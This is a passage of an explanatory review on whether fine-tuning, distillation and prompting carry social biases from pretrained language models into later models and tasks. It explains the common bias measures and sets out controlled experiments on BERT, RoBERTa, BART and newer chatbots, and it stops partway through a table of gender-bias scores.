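# Whether fine-tuning and distillation transfer or suppress social biases in language models

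## What are social biases in a language model, and how do fine-tuning and distillation work?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Developers of chatbots, search engines and translation services seldom train one from scratch and instead adapt an existing model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading public site for sharing them, and found large family trees in which one model descends from another. The two main forms of adaptation are fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller dataset, and distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The earlier model has usually learned social biases, which are systematic differences in how it represents or treats social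 groups, for example by gender, race, religion or age. Whether these biases reach the new model, and how strongly, depends a good deal on how the adaptation is done.

The standard example is BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in missing words. Given "(blank) is a doctor", it assigns a higher probability to "he" than to "she". In *Fair Distillation*, Delobelle and Berendt (2022) attribute this to the training text, where "he" is more frequent than "she" both overall and alongside "doctor".

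The training procedure makes this hard to avoid. Developers hide a word in a sentence, have the model predict it, and adjust the model's parameters to make the original word a little more probable. Over a very large body of text, the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies of words in each kind of context. If "he" opens such sentences four and a half times as often as "she", the model's best prediction is to make "he" four and a half times as probable. The procedure does not distinguish a rule of English (that "is" goes with "he" and not with "they") from a habit of writing about doctors as men. The same argument applies to the models behind today's chatbots, which predict the next word, such as the pronoun after "The doctor said that", instead of a hidden one.

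*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT on job titles from the 1,000 best-paid entries in a list of public employees in a Maryland county. BERT associated 88.5% of the titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". It did the same for 80.0% of adjectives that describe good character traits and 78.9% of adjectives that describe bad ones, so much of its lean towards men seems to have had little to do with status.

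Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that social biases can cause. Harm by representation is the stereotype itself, as when a model keeps writing doctors as men and so reinforces the idea that doctors are men. Harm by allocation occurs when a system distributes something, such as job interviews, unequally. Delobelle and Berendt place the first kind in pretraining and the second in the later task, where it may come from the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data or both. The claim that stereotypes in the pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour on the task is known as the bias transfer hypothesis. It needs separate evidence, because finding a stereotype in the pretrained model does not show that anyone will lose an interview.

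Calling a model biased also requires a judgement about what it should predict. Delobelle and Berendt assume that "he" and "she" should be equally likely before "is a doctor". Someone else might use the share of women among practising doctors as the standard. Measuring how far a model is from either standard doesn't settle which one is right.

### From pretraining to a finished model

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Task fine-tuning then trains it on labelled examples of one job, such as biographies marked with the person's occupation. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Preference training shows the model which of two answers people (or another model) preferred and makes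 it more likely to produce similar answers.

In the BERT period, developers mostly fine-tuned a pretrained model directly on a task. A modern chatbot normally goes through pretraining, then instruction tuning, then preference training, and developers can use distillation at any of these stages.

Task fine-tuning changes how bias can be observed. After a developer fine-tunes BERT to predict occupations from biographies, the model no longer fills in blanks, so nobody will see it choose "he" over "she". Any remaining association between gender and occupation will show up, if at all, as classification errors, such as wrongly labeling a woman "nurse" when her biography mentions a hospital.

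Much of the controlled evidence on bias comes from BERT and related models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks BERT and DistilBERT, a distilled version of it, among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025, so their use was not limited to research. But the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as in 2020, and no version of BERT was among the top ten models in the final year. Results from BERT's generation are best read as evidence about older models, though they remain useful because training objectives have changed much less than scale.

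### What a student learns from a teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its usual form. It builds on the idea that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. Given an image of a BMW, an image classifier will assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot". The difference reflects what the model has learned about how things resemble each other, which a student model trained only on correct labels doesn't receive.

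A language model computes a raw score $z_i$ (a "logit") for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, raising the small probabilities enough that they can influence training.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a teacher model scores four candidates for the blank in "(blank) is a doctor". The sentence in the training text is "She is a doctor".

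| Word | Teacher's score | Training sentence alone | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4 | 0% | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| she | 2.5 | 100% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| there | 1 | 0% | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| carrot | −4 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.1% |

The student learns from the training sentence alone that "she" is right and that the other three words are equally wrong. From the teacher's probabilities, it also learns that "there" is more plausible than "carrot", because "There is a doctor" is a good sentence and "Carrot is a doctor" is not. But the teacher also gives "he" about four and a half times the probability of "she", even though the actual word was "she". The student can therefore learn to associate "he" with "doctor" from text that contradicts the association.

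In practice developers combine the two signals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

The first term measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i t_i \log(t_i/s_i)$, where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word $i$. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every word. The second term is the student's ordinary prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true word $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues showed that a higher temperature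 $T$ shrinks the teacher's influence on each training step by roughly $1/T^2$, so the first term is multiplied by $T^2$ to restore it.

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, the student's loss on the doctor sentence is lowest when its probabilities are a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the teacher's probabilities and 10% on the true word from the training sentence. This gives 71% for "he" and 26% for "she", so the true word weakens the teacher's preference but is far from reversing it.

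These weights are realistic. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from the open Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters, weighting the loss 90% on matching the teacher and 10% on ordinary prediction. To save storage, they kept only the 256 most probable words at each position, out of about 131,000. This kind of cut would remove "carrot" but keep both pronouns. After pretraining the students by distillation, they applied instruction tuning and a simple form of preference training. The developers call the finished students' performance profile "extremely similar" to the teacher's, including its weakness at mathematics and at following instructions.

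DistilBERT gives a sense of how much a student model learns from its teacher. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, built a model 40% smaller than BERT that kept 97% of its score on a set of language-understanding tasks. When they retrained it without the term for matching the teacher's probabilities, the score fell by 2.96 points, compared with 0.31 when they removed the ordinary prediction loss. To illustrate the value of those probabilities, they use the phrase "the beginning of a beautiful", for which BERT ranks "day" and "life" highest but also gives some probability to many other sensible endings, such as "future" and "story". The teacher's probabilities also include biases, such as a preference for male doctors, and the loss trains the student to reproduce these along with the useful alternatives.

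Sanh and colleagues also added a third term to the loss to align the student's internal representations with the teacher's, and initialized the student with a copy of every second layer of BERT. Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, list the same three routes for passing knowledge from teacher to student (output probabilities, internal features and copied layers). A bias in DistilBERT could have come from BERT through any of them.

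An early experiment suggests how much a student can learn from a teacher's output probabilities alone. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits but removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

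### When only the teacher's text is available

All this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which the companies that own the strongest models mostly do not provide. Developers can still get the teacher's text, so the standard approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes for teachers such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that replacing the teacher's whole distribution with the single word it produced turns the distillation loss into the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Distillation is then the same procedure as fine-tuning, except that the teacher writes the training text.

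Training on the teacher's text can still transfer a bias, but less efficiently. If the developer samples 100 completions of the sentence from the teacher in the table, about 79 will begin with "he" and 18 with "she", and a student that trains on all of them will approach the teacher's proportions. If the developer instead always takes the teacher's most probable word, all 100 completions will begin with "he", and the student will learn a stronger association than the teacher had.

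Training on fixed text has a weakness, whoever wrote the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a student model in use continues from its own earlier output, which may lead to contexts the training text didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, the subject of their survey, the student generates text first, and the teacher then provides feedback on that text.

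Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that text-based distillation of American models into Chinese ones had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A project may need little text. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

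### Measuring the bias

Intrinsic measures of bias use a model's internal representations or word probabilities, while extrinsic measures use its performance on a task, such as its error rates by group. Two intrinsic measures and one extrinsic measure recur throughout the literature.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, comes from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. A model represents a sentence internally as a long list of numbers, a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of how similar the sentences are to the model. SEAT puts words into bland templates ("This is a doctor", "He is here") and compares two sets of sentences about groups, $X$ and $Y$, with two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$. For each group sentence $w$ it computes

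$$s(w, A, B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then the effect size

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

For example, $A$ might contain sentences about doctors and $B$ sentences about nurses. If "He is here" has an average cosine of 0.62 with the sentences in $A$ and 0.52 with those in $B$, its $s$ is 0.10. If $s$ is 0.06 for "This is a man", 0.02 for "This is a woman" and −0.02 for "She is here", the male mean is 0.08 and the female mean is 0. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.045, so $d$ is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. To test whether such a value could be due to chance, researchers reshuffle the group sentences between $X$ and $Y$ many times and count how often the difference is larger.

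May and colleagues acknowledged that their test can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none. In BERT, they found a highly significant association of men and women with mathematics and art, but no significant association with science and art, although both comparisons should capture nearly the same stereotype.

Kurita and colleagues responded to results like these by querying BERT's predictions directly. Their log-probability bias score takes two steps for each pronoun. First, find the probability of "he" in "(blank) is a doctor". Then hide the profession too, and find the probability of "he" in "(blank) is a (blank)", which reflects how common the pronoun is when there is no other evidence. The association is the logarithm of the ratio, and the bias score is the difference between the pronouns:

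$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{p_{\text{he, prior}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{p_{\text{she, prior}}}$$

For the teacher in the table, with priors of 40% for "he" and 20% for "she", the score is $\log(0.785/0.40) - \log(0.175/0.20)$, or $0.67 + 0.13 \approx 0.81$. A score of zero would mean that the word "doctor" does not change the odds of "he" against "she". A score of 0.81 means that it multiplies those odds by about 2.2. The score deliberately leaves out the two-to-one preference for "he" that is already in the priors.

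This method found significant effects in BERT for each of five associations taken from psychology, while a word-level relative of SEAT found none. The method is still in use, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a paper on gender in BERT, describes it among the established template methods. It requires the model's word probabilities, and SEAT requires the model's internal vectors, so neither can be used on a chatbot whose owner releases only text.

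The true-positive-rate gap needs no access to the inside of a model. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the sentence that named the occupation, and trained classifiers to recover it. For a gender $g$ and an occupation $y$, the true-positive rate is the share of people of that gender and occupation whom the classifier recognises, and the gap is the difference between the genders:

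$$\mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\,\sim\! g, Y=y)$$

Here $Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted one, and $\sim\! g$ is the other gender (the data recorded only two). One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so the gap for women was −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but their share of the surgeons the classifier recognised was $\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 11.6\%$. Using this classifier to find surgeons would cause harm by allocation, because a recruiter would start from a pool with an even smaller share of women than the profession has.

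These figures come from a simple classifier that based its predictions on which words a biography contained and did not use a pretrained language model. Removing first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them, because other words still indicated gender.

### Transfer, amplification and suppression

If a student distilled from the teacher with the score of 0.81 scores 0.8 on the same test, the bias has transferred. A score of 1.2 would mean the bias was amplified, and a score of 0.3 would mean it was suppressed. At −0.8, the student would favor "she" about as strongly as its teacher favored "he", so it would have a new bias and be no fairer.

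Real comparisons need more care than this. Training involves chance, so two students of the same teacher can differ. Hessenthaler and colleagues therefore trained three teachers for each task from different random starting points. A difference smaller than the ordinary spread between runs is not evidence that one model is more biased than another. On one of their tests, a higher score means less bias, because the test counts how often a model correctly avoids inferring a person's gender from an occupation. And a poor student that has barely learned what "doctor" means will score near zero on the log-probability test because the word does not affect its predictions.

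The blank-filling test no longer applies once a model has been fine-tuned into a classifier. A sensible way to test for transfer is to compare two classifiers that had the same fine-tuning but started from pretrained models with different amounts of bias. If the true-positive-rate gap follows the difference between the pretrained models, the bias has transferred. If both classifiers end up with the same gap, it most likely comes from the fine-tuning data. Intrinsic and extrinsic measures can also give different results for the same model. Kurita and colleagues compared their score with the behaviour of a BERT-based system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and found a statistically significant but weak correlation of 0.207.

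## Does a bias learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning for a task?

The bias transfer hypothesis has a strong form, in which stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harm on the task, and a weak form, in which the pretrained model accounts for most, but not necessarily all, of that harm. Both forms predict that a less biased pretrained model will produce a less biased classifier. If that is right, the few organisations that pretrain models could fix a bias once for everyone; otherwise, each developer who fine-tunes a model has to deal with it separately.

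Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they divided the true-positive rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The second was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They measured how much more often the classifier flags a harmless comment (a false positive) when it contains one of 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". A platform using a classifier with this bias could censor people for mentioning their own identity.

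They also measured the pretrained model's bias. For occupations, they used the log-probability bias score. For groups, they had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences such as "Muslim people are (blank)" and scored how negative its 20 most probable words were.

Before fine-tuning, they changed the pretrained model in three ways. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining. They added random noise to its word vectors. And they applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which the vectors of gendered words differ most, and subtracts the part of each vector $h$ that lies along them:

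$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle v_j$$

That part disappears when $\gamma = 1$, the standard setting. Steed and colleagues used values up to $\gamma = 50$, which reverses that part and makes it 49 times as large.

None of these alterations changed the occupation classifier much. The table gives the correlation, across occupations or group terms, between each altered classifier's biases and those of the classifier built on intact RoBERTa.

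| Change to the pretrained model | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |

The correlation would still be perfect if every gap had halved, so the sizes of the gaps also matter. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simple classifier, which had no pretraining, had the same ratio.

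The toxicity results are less clear. Noise and random weights modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. The version with random weights was also only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one, so its errors are harder to interpret.

### The skew in the fine-tuning data

In ordinary RoBERTa, the bias before fine-tuning does correlate with the bias afterwards, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for group terms. But both could have a common cause. The web pages in the pretraining data and the biographies in the fine-tuning data come from the same culture, and a profession with few women will look male in both. Steed and colleagues separated the two with a regression, which in simplified form is

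$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot (\text{pretrained bias}) + \beta_2 \cdot (\text{share of women in the data})$$

The results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, which predicts that $\beta_1$ will be significant and larger than $\beta_2$. For unmodified RoBERTa, the pretrained bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%, and $\beta_1$ became slightly negative. Across all the pretrained versions, $\beta_2$ was 0.633, so a rise of ten percentage points in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio ($e^{0.0633} \approx 1.065$). Reducing the pretrained bias by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%.

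Pretrained bias mattered more for toxic comments than for the previous task. A one-standard-deviation increase in RoBERTa's negativity towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false positives, compared with 6.3% for a ten-point increase in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic. So the weak form fails on this task too, although the pretrained model still mattered.

To test whether skewed data explain the gap between women and men, Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until the numbers were equal. The classifier's biases barely changed, and correlated at 0.94 with those from the unbalanced data.

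The likely reason is that the share of women is only a proxy for what the classifier learns from. If 150 of 1,000 surgeons' biographies are about women, and these mention patient care more often, as nurses' biographies do, then discarding 700 of the men's biographies leaves 150 of each, but the women's still read more like those of nurses. Occupations with few women may also be the ones where the wording of women's biographies differs most from the norm, in which case the regression coefficient for the share of women would reflect an effect of the wording. A correlation between the share of women and the result across occupations doesn't mean that changing the share will change the result.

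Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments on BERT at the bank Wells Fargo and tested this explanation. Balancing failed again. They then searched for common words whose vectors in BERT lay close to those of "he" and "she", checked by hand that the words were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This time the gaps moved towards zero, and for ordinary pretrained BERT they shrank in every occupation. Much of the bias does seem to lie in the wording, with the counts only a proxy for it. But deleting the words hides a person's gender from the classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how it would treat a biography that still contained them.

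### What pretraining can supply on its own

Deletion had a different result on the toxicity task. Steed and colleagues removed every fine-tuning comment that mentioned one of the 50 group terms, for both pretrained RoBERTa and the version with random weights. The figures are again correlations with the original pattern of bias.

| | All comments kept | Comments with group terms removed |
|---|---|---|
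| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared when the model was neither pretrained nor fine-tuned on comments about the groups. When the model was pretrained but the fine-tuning data contained none of these terms, the pattern remained almost intact. This classifier even labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult from the web. A small number of mentions in the fine-tuning data was also enough to give the version with random weights similar biases.

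Pretraining and the fine-tuning data can therefore each produce much of the bias without the other, which helps explain why removing only one reduces it so little. When the classifier's bias remains without pretraining, the main experiment shows only that pretraining was not necessary for it. Pretrained bias may still matter in cases the fine-tuning data don't cover.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a simple mathematical account of such gaps. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, and a fine-tuning example $x$ with the label $y$ (0 or 1). The gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is

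$$\nabla \ell = (\sigma(w^{\top}x) - y)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The gradient is always a multiple of $x$, so training can move the weights only in directions that the fine-tuning examples contain. If the pretrained weights respond to a feature that is absent from all of these examples, the response stays exactly as it was. Real networks are not linear, but "gay" in the filtered toxicity data is a similar case.

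Salman and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some pictures of dogs in the pretraining data and then fine-tuned on images without any squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors, more often when they had retrained only the last layer than the whole network. They then added squares to fine-tuning images at random, so that a square no longer predicted anything. Retraining the whole network now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. They also pretrained a model on faces, where most of the men were old and most of the women young. After the researchers retrained its last layer on a balanced set, the model was still more likely to call men old.

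The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one image model to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four, retraining every layer, to detect 11 other attributes from 1,024 images each. For four of the 11 attributes, the model pretrained on gender had a larger difference in false positives between women and men than any of the other models. The bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was hard to see and when it was strongly associated with one gender. For bags under the eyes, one of the four, the choice of pretrained model stopped mattering at around 4,096 fine-tuning images.

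These numbers do not apply directly to text. Still, Steed and colleagues tested for transfer with over 400,000 biographies and almost 130,000 comments, enough data that one would expect fine-tuning to overwrite most of the pretrained bias. Many developers have far less data, and their models may keep more of that bias.

Wang and Russakovsky also found that slightly weakening the link between gender and an attribute in the fine-tuning data, by moving the balance from 20% to 30%, cut the bias almost in half without hurting performance. This seems at odds with the failure of balancing in the biographies. One possible reason for the difference is that gender in a photograph is a strong signal that a model can learn to ignore, while biographies of women and men differ in many small ways that are also relevant to the occupation.

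### Invented nationalities

The tasks so far are all classification. A classifier gets a new output layer, which learns its categories entirely from the fine-tuning labels. A model fine-tuned to write summaries still predicts words, as it did in pretraining, so the associations it learned then may affect its output more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, examined BART and PEGASUS, two models from the BERT period, after fine-tuning to summarise news. They took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies and changed only the person's name, replacing it with one from another country. When they renamed a French sprinter Naoki Tsukahara, the article still described him as French, but BART's summary described him as born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

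BART invented a nationality to match the new name in 27.1% of summaries when the name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African, and 2.8% when it was from the Americas. To see whether this came from pretraining, Ladhak and colleagues gave the models before fine-tuning the sentence "(name) is a citizen of (blank)". BART chose the right country for 71% of the Asian names but 14% of those from the Americas. Across countries, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the rate of invented nationalities was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS.

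They then varied the model and the fine-tuning. PEGASUS copies longer passages from the article, so it has fewer chances to invent anything, and its rate for Asian names was 4.6%. Fine-tuning BART on two cleaner news collections also lowered the rates, but the correlation with the pretrained associations rose to 0.91 and 0.94. When they trained only small added modules (adapters) and left the rest of BART unchanged, the overall rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, and the summaries got slightly worse. The distribution of errors across nationalities stayed nearly the same throughout.

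This is good evidence of transfer, because the pattern persisted when the fine-tuning data changed. An experiment that altered the pretrained model would be stronger evidence, but Ladhak and colleagues did not attempt one. They also note that the associations need not be stereotypes in the usual sense. A Vietnamese or Korean name may point to one country, while a Swahili name could come from several. That would explain how the model learned the association, but the summaries would be just as wrong.

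More recent work suggests that fine-tuning can reduce the problem. *AdvSumm* (2025) reports that a version of BART trained adversarially to resist such biases invented Asian nationalities significantly less often than ordinary BART, although the rate was slightly higher for a few pairs of countries.

### Corrections that carry over

If fine-tuning preserves some of what a model has learned, it might also preserve a bias correction. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tests this by fine-tuning RoBERTa twice. The first round trained the model to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on group terms. The second replaced the output layer and trained the model on a different dataset without any correction.

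The correction works through the loss. For each group term $w$ in a text $x$, they measured how much the model's prediction changed when they deleted the term, $\phi(w, x)$, and added a penalty to the ordinary loss $\ell_c$:

$$\ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w} \|\phi(w,x)\|^2$$

A model receives a high penalty if it calls "I am a Muslim" hateful because of the word "Muslim". The table shows how unevenly the final models wrongly flagged test sentences about different groups as hateful, where lower is fairer. The two datasets come from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each was used for the first round of training before a second round on the other.

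| Training | Final dataset: Gab | Final dataset: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no correction | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Two rounds, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Two rounds, correction in the first | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| One round, with correction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The correction carried over, but the second row shows that most of the improvement came from an extra round of training on a similar task. The further gain from the correction, 1.8 points on Gab, is smaller than the spread between runs. The evidence is clearer when the two rounds used different halves of the Gab data. The score was then 17.7 after an uncorrected first round and 10.0 after a corrected one. Correcting the bias in the final round still worked best.

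In one test, the method produced a more biased model than fine-tuning on the final task alone. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa first on the biographies, with a correction for gender, and then on coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points. This was smaller than the 10.5-point gap after an uncorrected first round, but larger than the 8.0-point gap for a model fine-tuned only on coreference.

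These results are compatible with the failure of SentDebias, which changes word vectors without regard to any task. Jin and colleagues instead changed how the model used group terms to make a particular kind of judgement, and the next dataset required the same kind. They found that the model's reliance on group terms stayed low throughout the second round, as did the gradient of that reliance, which indicates how readily further training would change it.

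### Do intrinsic measures predict behaviour on the task?

Researchers often use an intrinsic measure instead of testing a finished system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether this is justified. They used word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, and made the vectors more or less biased. They then trained coreference and hate speech detection systems on each version, in English and Spanish, and compared the results with the vectors' scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the word-level test on which SEAT is based.

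Across hundreds of models, they found no correlation that held in general. It was moderate and positive for coreference with word2vec, absent in most other conditions, and negative in some.

Part of the problem may be that the two kinds of test often measure different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task's own test data. The correlation was now moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the coreference system's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) was about 0.1 lower on one set of sentences than on the other. The choice of data can also create a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation from earlier work that had used the same dataset for both measures. The correlation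 vanished ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset.

The choice of measure also matters. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with the gaps between women and men, and others less strongly. Five models are very few for such a comparison.

A weak correlation can't show by itself whether bias transfers, because it could also mean that the intrinsic measure failed to capture the bias. The main experiments depend on such measures to different degrees. When Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa random weights, they erased any bias from pretraining, however one measures it, and the occupation gaps remained. Their result with SentDebias depends more on the measure, since the method may have lowered the log-probability score but left other traces of gender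 in the vectors. Jin and colleagues compared finished classifiers and needed no intrinsic measure. Ladhak and colleagues did need one, but theirs tested the same link between name and country that later appeared in the summaries. The weak correlations do undermine the inference from a good intrinsic score to a fair product.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in a more modern design, in which a chatbot-style language model answers questions about images. They chose ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and trained only the small network in between.

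They compared several measures of bias, for attributes such as gender and skin tone, before and after this training. None of the 28 correlations they calculated was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). But with ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate amount of transfer.

Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that training the connecting network fits the image representations to the language model, which makes them more alike. The average similarity between the ten versions rose from 0.940 to 0.994. But all ten systems used the same language model, Phi-3, so comparing them would not reveal any bias that came from it.

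*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examines the related question of whether an association predicts a decision in current chatbots. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. When the models had to divide 100 points between levels of status, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 points.

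The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, whose records were identical except for their names. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold Abdullah X had set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. The other three gave less precise or borderline results, with no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

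Abdullah X tested the models as released, without further fine-tuning, so it does not test transfer. It does show that a current model can have a strong association but hardly use it when given better evidence about a person. The developers' instruction and preference training may be part of the reason.

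## Do prompts, instruction tuning and preference training remove biases or hide them?

Prompting is the simplest way to adapt a language model. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so there is more reason to expect biases learned in pretraining to carry over.

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested this at Apple on four open, instruction-tuned models. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain a pronoun and two occupations with gender stereotypes. In half of the sentences, grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse and thanked her". In the other half it does not, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she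 was late". For each occupation $o$, the bias is

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{he}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{she})$$

The overall score is the average absolute value of $b_o$ across occupations. Mackraz and colleagues measured it first by letting the model continue a text, and then by asking a multiple-choice question that included "Unknown" as an option. The table gives the scores in percentage points. The few-shot prompts contained three worked examples.

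| Model | Continuing a text | Few-shot prompt | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

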